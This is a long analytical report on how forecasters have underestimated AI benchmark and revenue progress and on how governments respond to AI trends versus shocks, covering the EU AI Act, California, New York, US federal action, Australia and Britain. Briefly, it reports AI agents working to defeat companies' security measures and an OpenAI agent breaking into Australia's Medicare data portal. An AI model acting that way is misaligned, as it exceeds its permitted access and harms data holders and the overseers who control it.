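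In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compares commentary on AI to early reactions to COVID-19. In early 2020, politicians and journalists treated a global pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth in cases had made one obvious. Schrittwieser sees the same error when people notice that a model still makes mistakes and conclude that AI will never do the job well, or see little difference between two consecutive releases and conclude that progress has stopped.

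The criticism of comparing only consecutive releases is sound, but Covid-19 is a weaker reason to trust the AI trend. Schrittwieser picked an epidemic that kept growing. Someone who had extrapolated the early growth of SARS in 2003 would have predicted a global catastrophe, but health authorities stopped that outbreak within months. Epidemiologists also know why infections grow exponentially and what ends the growth, whereas the AI trend depends on investment, computing power and new ideas, which could speed up or run out. Finding out whether commentators on AI share the bias would require checking their past forecasts.

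The pandemic lesson that applies best to AI comes from February 2020, when Britain didn't need to forecast the epidemic's exact course to build up testing, model a lockdown or settle which legal powers it would use. Similar steps for AI would be to develop independent tests of dangerous capabilities and draft emergency powers before anyone is sure of needing them. Governments already knew that distancing slows an infection, but they know much less about which restrictions would make a powerful AI system safe. Early preparation for AI would therefore have to include finding out which restrictions work.

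## Have forecasters and the public underestimated AI progress?

Since 2021, researchers have asked several groups for numerical forecasts of AI progress, so we can check whether people expect too little, as Schrittwieser believes. On the whole, these groups underestimated progress, though less consistently than the best-known examples suggest, and bias isn't the only possible reason.

### Forecasts and outcomes since 2021

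In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised one of the first AI forecasting contests. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores that AI models would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on a particular risk or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are now known.

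Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the year ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, helped analyse the answers of 421 people. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations who answer new questions every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. Ajeya Cotra published personal forecasts in January 2026 and revised them a month later in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

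The table gives median forecasts, except where it gives the probability that forecasters assigned to what later happened.

| Forecasters | Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, for June 2022 | MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| | MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Close |
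| | Recognising images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
| 2022 tournament | MATH result | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Happened | Too low |
| | MMLU result | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Happened | Too low |
| | QuALITY result (questions on long texts) | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Happened | Too low |
| | Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened | Too low |
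| AI Digest, for 2025 | RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
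| | Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |
| | OpenAI raises its rating of cybersecurity and autonomy risk | 60% and 65% | Both happened | About right |
| | OpenAI raises its rating of chemical and biological risk | 30% | Happened | Too low |
| LEAP experts | Hard coding problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| | Longest time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Very probably too low |
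| | AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | Happened by November 2026 | Sooner than most expected |
| Cotra | Longest time horizon at 50% success, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February | Very probably too low |

Of these 21 forecasts, 14 were too low or very probably will prove to be, three were too high, and four were about right. If each miss had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 14 of the 17 being too low would have been less than 1%. But that calculation assumes the misses are independent, and several concern the same benchmarks or companies.

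In the 2022 tournament, multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, compared with 1 in 500 for the experts. But multiplying treats the results as independent, and all four depended on how fast language models improved. Someone who thought progress this fast was 10% likely could reasonably have given each result about 10%, and their four misses would then reflect one unlikely event rather than four.

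The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so a general reluctance to expect change cannot explain their errors about AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and the experts predicted 60 times as much.

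Across all 38 questions, the average individual did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so the result doesn't show that extending trends would have worked for AI. Steinhardt's second round, for June 2023, suggests that the choice of forecasters also matters. Hypermind's forecasters again expected too little progress, but those on another platform, Metaculus, did well.

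### Good forecasts of benchmarks, poor forecasts of revenue

The AI Digest survey is the best evidence that people can predict AI benchmarks a year ahead. Participants could give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, though only 70% did for Cybench. But these forecasters were far from typical. Half expected machines that surpass people at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought such machines had more than a 10% chance of causing something as bad as human extinction.

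Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores thought AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. They misjudged the companies' behaviour more than their models. On SWE-bench Verified, many forecasters expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, as had happened on other benchmarks, but the scores stopped nearer 80%.

For revenue, only 58% of forecasters' ranges contained the actual figure. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from the correct one would have given about $22 billion. The outdated starting figure may therefore account for about 40% of the gap between the median forecast and actual revenue. The rest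 came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a single year, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

The survey also shows how forecasters reacted to a sudden jump. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Forecasters were right to raise their estimates sharply, but they raised them somewhat too far. Part of the excess may have come from a difference in scoring, because Epoch's tests determined the final result, and its own test of o3 gave only 18.7%.

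### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The LEAP experts are more like the people a government would consult, and their forecasts have been less accurate. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they predicted AI scores on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

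The experts were too pessimistic, apparently by five years, but this result alone can't establish the size of the error because the set had only 15 problems. One reader of the post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

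Their forecasts of the time horizon looked too low almost as quickly. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts predicted that the longest horizon at an 80% success rate would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

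The same survey asked when the horizon would reach 8 hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.2 doublings, as is growth from 3.4 to 8. The experts apparently expected the horizon to grow by about the same factor in the three or four years after 2026 as in the last eight months of 2026. Medians from two questions may not describe any one person's view. Some experts may also have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the recent trend did not suggest one that abrupt.

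In August and September 2025, LEAP also asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000. The median expert gave a probability of 60%, but a quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). In November 2026, mathematicians at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

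Most experts correctly thought this would probably happen but were wrong about when. Someone who gave it a 60% chance, spread evenly across the years, would have put the chance of it happening in the first fourteen months, by November 2026, at about 7%. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put more of the 60% in later years, leaving less than 7% for those months.

Cotra reached her January forecast of 24 hours by extending the trend since 2019, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and adding a little in case progress had sped up. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours, at least two doublings above the old one. She doubted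 that METR would be able to measure horizons that long, and she was right, since its limit is 16 hours. Her January forecast was very probably too low, but it may never be possible to check the revised one.

Despite this large revision, Cotra kept her probability that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026 at 10%. In January, other forecasters had told her that this seemed a bit high, and she now thought it about right. A forecaster can be badly wrong about a benchmark without having much reason to change a more important belief.

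LEAP's later surveys don't yet add much to this record, because it will take years to find out who was right about most of what they cover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers dangers such as catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits such as longer lives.

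### Have the experts changed their minds enough?

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster started from a poor estimate or because they responded too weakly to news. To tell these apart, we need to ask the same people the same question twice. LEAP has done this once, asking in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040. It used a ten-point scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

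| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The forecast revision test can't yet show whether people revised their forecasts too little after nine months of rapid progress. It compares a revision with the error that remains, which will be unknown until 2040. A small revision would be correct for someone who had already expected most of that progress, or who thought that better coding models are weak evidence about AI's place in society fourteen years later. The experts underreacted only if the progress was both surprising and relevant. Their coding forecast suggests that some of it was surprising, but doesn't show whether it was relevant.

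The averages also hide a lot of movement in both directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. It's hard to think of news that should have moved so many people in opposite directions, so part of the movement is probably noise. If a third survey found that the people who had raised their estimates tended to raise them again, that would be a sign of underreaction.

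Superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as experts did, closing half the gap between the two groups. This suggests that the superforecasters' first estimates were too low or that they learned from the experts. The public started with the lowest estimates and raised them least, so it fell further behind both groups.

Estimates of when AI will match human abilities have also moved earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found this shift in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Between 2022 and 2023, the median AI researcher's date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Since the event hasn't happened, nobody can say whether this 13-year revision was too small or too large. The wording of the question also had a much larger effect than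 a year of progress. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median answer was 2116. Given a 69-year gap between answers to two similar questions, the researchers probably don't have a firm belief that they could revise by the correct amount.

LEAP has also had problems with wording. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities, for example a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a predicted share of the panel is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The Institute corrected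 its description in December 2025. The same critic complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a great deal of progress, which may have pulled answers upwards. One of LEAP's researchers replied that some panelists thought that scenario had already come true.

### Unwelcome conclusions

The public expects less from AI than experts do. The median member of the public predicted that AI would score 50% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median expert predicted 75%. Exponential growth bias could contribute to this gap, but people may also resist conclusions they dislike.

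The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* describes two experiments in which Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner tested both ideas with several hundred Americans. Participants answered questions about AI and humans decades from now, and tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do. They also rejected the unpleasant implications of fast progress, even when they had predicted the rate of growth themselves. If that is right, teaching people about exponential growth won't be enough, because some will work out the result and still not believe it.

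The experiments show that participants' answers didn't follow from the growth they assumed. They can't show that participants were wrong about AI, because the questions were about a distant future. Wishful thinking doesn't explain the AI Digest results. Most of those forecasters were very worried about AI, and they still predicted only about half of the actual revenue.

### Did progress itself speed up?

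Forecasters who sensibly extend a steady trend will predict too little if progress accelerates. Cotra's forecast is an example. If a 5-hour time horizon doubles every 7 months, as METR originally estimated, it reaches about 16 hours in a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for newer models at about 3.5 months, which would give 54 hours. An unbiased forecaster could have picked either trend in January 2026.

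Part of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in the test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the results of seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new task sets. One doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 on the new one. This change alone would shorten a doubling time of 7 months to a little under 6, or to 5 at the edge of the confidence interval, so most of the acceleration remains after accounting for it.

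On other measures, progress seems to have sped up in 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found an acceleration around then in three of four measures. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed none. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the pace roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025.

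In November 2026, OpenAI released data that seemed to show a much larger acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At that rate it falls as much in six months as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

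gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall in loss is a period of catching up and should end. This fits what Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

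A lower loss also needn't mean an equally large gain in ability. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o only 127. Two indices that combine many benchmarks, one from Epoch and one from METR, don't show the break in trend that the loss does. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

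The break in OpenAI's loss came too late to explain most of the forecasting record. It dates from February 2026, after every outcome in the AI Digest survey and after GPT-5.2's coding score. The two time-horizon surprises came from Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's. The 2024 acceleration is a better excuse for the participants in the 2022 tournament, who could hardly have known about it. But forecasters in late 2025 had more than a year of faster progress to look at, and the first round of Steinhardt's contest ended before any of these changes.

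### The argument that growth is levelling off

If progress was about to slow down, the experts' low forecasts for the coming years might still prove right. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made this case on 4 February 2026. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the ceiling. They placed the curve's inflection point, where it is steepest, on 6 June 2025. At that point σ is one half, so the ceiling must be twice the curve's height on that date. The horizons METR measured for o3, released that April, and GPT-5, released that August, suggest a ceiling of no more than about seven hours.

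The curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, but this is weak evidence because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so the few newest models largely determined the result. METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

They offered a second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. New breakthroughs can keep the product growing almost exponentially for a long time, but it levels off without them. In this model, the inflection point for reasoning was 6 June 2026.

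The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) considered the paper refuted almost at once, because OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day that kept to the exponential trend. This judgment was premature, because the second model's projections stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and no release in February could have distinguished them. Even the single curve remained consistent with the data for a while, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 started below seven hours.

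Later data are much less favourable to both models. The record horizon at 80% success doubled between April and May 2026. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best score rose by 3 points in the four months before GPT-5's release in August 2025 and by 8.5 points in the seven months after, when the single curve should have been flattening. Since July the time horizon has been too long to measure reliably, but as of December neither Epoch's index nor METR's had fallen below its earlier trend. Growth will presumably slow eventually, but there is no sign in these figures that it already has.

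### Surprising questions and useful models

The record may also exaggerate the bias, because people choose which questions to ask and which results to publicise. Researchers like benchmarks on which current models do badly, and scores on these have far more room to rise than to fall. A forecast that missed by a factor of two also gets more attention than one that was right. Selective publicity is less of a problem for the AI Digest survey, because its organisers chose the questions beforehand and reported every answer. Its results were also the most balanced, with forecasts close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

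Much of the evidence also comes from a few sources. In an audit of 71 measurements of AI progress, Costa found that 73% came from METR's time horizon programme, so a fault in METR's tasks would affect several of these forecasts at once.

High benchmark scores can also overstate how useful AI is in practice. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Someone who underestimated the scores because they doubted that AI would be of much practical use may still have been partly right about its usefulness.

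Revenue is the main evidence against this defence. The AI Digest forecasters underestimated revenue more than anything else, and customers pay for models they expect to be useful, though some are experimenting. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters did worse on AI's practical effects partly because good data to extrapolate from were scarcer. More such data would probably improve forecasts of these effects, which matter more to a government than forecasts of the next mathematics score.

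## Do governments respond to the trend in AI or only to shocks?

A government can follow AI forecasts closely and still leave its laws unchanged for years. Political scientists have observed that public policy tends to stay almost the same for long periods and then change a great deal at once. If this holds for AI, laws will fall further behind as AI gradually improves, until some event leads to a large revision.

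### Long stillness and sudden change

In the early 1990s Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones named this pattern punctuated equilibrium. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) describes an example from Social Security, the American pension programme. Congress made only two very minor changes to it between 1939 and 1950, although two presidents and several commissions called for reform. Then a single law raised benefits by 77%. Real spending on the programme had grown 3% the year before, and it grew 25% and 37% in the next two years.

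Budgets show the same pattern on a larger scale. Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, looked at almost 4,000 yearly changes in about 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2008. Most were between −5% and +15%, but extreme changes, including increases above 150%, were far more common than in a bell curve (the distribution had "fat tails").

Jones and colleagues measured this with kurtosis. They took each change's distance from the average, raised it to the fourth power, averaged the results, and divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a budget stayed the same for 98 years, rose by 50% in one year and fell by 50% in another, the kurtosis of its annual changes would be 50.

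| Yearly or periodic change in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Votes in House elections | 3.7 |
| Share prices (Dow Jones index) | 7.6 |
| Presidents' executive orders | 9.8 |
| *New York Times* coverage of political topics | 10.2 |
| Laws passed by Congress | 23.8 |
| House hearings | 29.3 |
| Federal spending | 59.6 |
| Spending approved by Congress | 85.3 |

The first of two main explanations is limited attention. Officials watch a few indicators and neglect the rest, so they may not notice a gradual change until it becomes impossible to ignore. They then revise their whole view of the issue at once. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, call this disproportionate information processing.

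The second is friction, the cost of getting a decision through an institution. Jones and colleagues write the response R to a signal S as

R = βS − C

where β is the benefit of responding to the signal and C is the cost of acting. Nothing happens until the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose every month of AI progress makes one more unit of regulation worthwhile, but passing any law takes as much effort as 24 units are worth. A legislature that understood AI perfectly would still do nothing for two years and then pass a large law.

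Limited attention therefore lengthens the recognition lag, while friction lengthens the decision lag. The table gives some idea of how much each matters. Share traders face few procedures, so the kurtosis of 7.6 must come from limited attention or from news that is itself uneven. Laws and budgets need agreement from many people, and their kurtosis is much higher. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction also increases at later stages of policymaking in Belgium and Denmark.

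The ranking isn't perfect. Holding a hearing is easier than passing a law, yet hearings have the higher kurtosis, perhaps because a few extreme values have a large effect on the measure. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* raises the more serious problem that fat tails are evidence of friction or inattention only if the pressures on government are fairly even over time. Measures such as public opinion vary much more in some periods than in others. Policy changes would also have fat tails if a government responded in exact proportion to these uneven pressures, so the pattern alone can't show that anyone underreacted.

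Baumgartner adds that a large change usually requires people to lose faith in the existing policy. Its defenders can normally say that it has worked for a long time, but defenders of the mortgage rules could not say that after the financial crisis of 2007. Although AI policy had no such record to defend, officials could make a similar argument about the models, since each release had so far done little visible harm.

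### What makes an event a shock

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984, and Birkland's *After Disaster* applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm concentrated in one place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies this definition to Covid-19.

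Politicians normally notice slow problems through indicators, such as case counts or, for AI, benchmark scores. DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp line between indicators and sudden shocks. In the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, indicators worsened so quickly that they affected politics much as a disaster would. Covid-19 dominated Congress's agenda in 2020 even though experts had long expected a pandemic. Steady progress in AI could have a similar effect on politics if it were fast enough.

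Many disasters don't change policy. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom lead to new laws, because each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A single event is usually not enough, and governments more often act after they have accumulated experience with a problem. Even a new law doesn't prove that a government learned anything, since it may only give more money to existing programmes.

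### The European Union before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for software that screened job applicants and none for spam filters. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which can do both tasks and many others.

*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in August 2021. It says Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of national governments, suggested separate treatment for these models that November, and France developed the idea in 2022. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape these provisions, and so has an interest in presenting the process as foresighted. But *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory,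 a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, also dates the European Parliament's debate to the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

ChatGPT still changed the EU AI Act. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators. In late 2022, the Council wanted to leave the hard questions about general-purpose models to the Commission. In June 2023, the Parliament voted for dedicated rules for these models. That December, after 36 hours of negotiation, the Council and Parliament agreed on duties for all of them and stricter duties for the most capable. The trend had put the issue on the agenda, and the shock of ChatGPT apparently made the rules stronger and more urgent.

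It hasn't made them take effect quickly. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), which it updated in October 2026, the Act applies in stages:

- **2 February 2025:** bans on certain uses of AI.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for providers of general-purpose models, though the Commission could not enforce them for another year.
- **2 August 2026:** most other rules, and enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.
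- **2 December 2027:** rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants.
- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to comply, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

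### California and New York

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he explained that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets up a system for reporting serious incidents. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) cites the experts' report and the lack of a federal law as reasons for SB 53, and doesn't mention any accident.

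A year later, California acted in response to incidents involving AI. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to people who apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI, and to AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security measures. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the vetoed bill, including a "kill switch" for shutting a model down.

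Of these cases, this one is the closest to a controlled comparison, because the same governor rejected the idea of a shutoff when the danger was a forecast and returned to it after incidents. But AI also improved during the two years in between, which might have changed Newsom's mind anyway. The order is also much weaker than the bill. It asks experts to consider a shutoff but doesn't yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

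New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it in line with California's. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul defended the law by saying that the federal government didn't care about protecting people from AI, which is again an argument about missing rules rather than an incident.

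### The federal record in the United States

In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the government the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president can issue or revoke an executive order alone, which let Biden respond early and made his response easy to undo. The speed of both decisions fits the low kurtosis of executive orders.

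In his next major step, on 11 December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The incidents that Newsom's order mentions came before the accord and may have prompted it, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they did.

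Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compares three proposals:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, so far a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

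All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it at the beginning of 2027, those measures would start in the middle of 2028 and apply to models that legislators have not yet seen.

### Australia, Britain and the United Nations

Australia is a clear case of action after an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher action, according to Information Age's article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

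By Birkland's definition, the shock was the disclosure in September, because neither the public nor the government knew of the breach until then. The response may be proportionate, because even a break-in that does little damage can be strong evidence of what AI agents will do without permission, just as the first burned O-ring was strong evidence about the shuttle. Tests might have provided the same information, but they don't usually involve a government's own health data.

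Two announcements in November 2026 look more like responses to the trend. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) gives his reason as a tipping point that could be near, when AI starts to improve itself without human direction. He was therefore responding to a forecast rather than to reported harm. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of risks. But he also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Britain may have recognised the trend early and still not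 be close to a binding decision.

A week before Burnham's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, November 2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight to back the framework. His request concerns AI risks in general, which suggests a response to the trend. But both the request and Burnham's speech came after the year's incidents, so neither is clear evidence that governments act without a shock.

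Guterres's deadline is ambitious by the standards of international negotiation. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments agreed that month to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, but haven't decided whether the rules will be binding. Faster agreements tend to require less of their signatories. For example, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

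### Where the time went

The table divides the time each measure took into three lags. The recognition lag runs from the first clear evidence of the relevant capability to the first proposal. For Europe's rules on general-purpose AI, it starts with GPT-3, which showed in May 2020 that one model could do many tasks without special training for each. For laws about catastrophic risks, it starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. The figures are in months, rounded.

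| Measure | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Total | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | 18 | 30 | 14, or 26 to enforcement | 62, or 74 to enforcement | Outside warnings, then ChatGPT |
| California's SB 53 | 11 | 20 | 3 | 34 | Expert report, lack of federal law |
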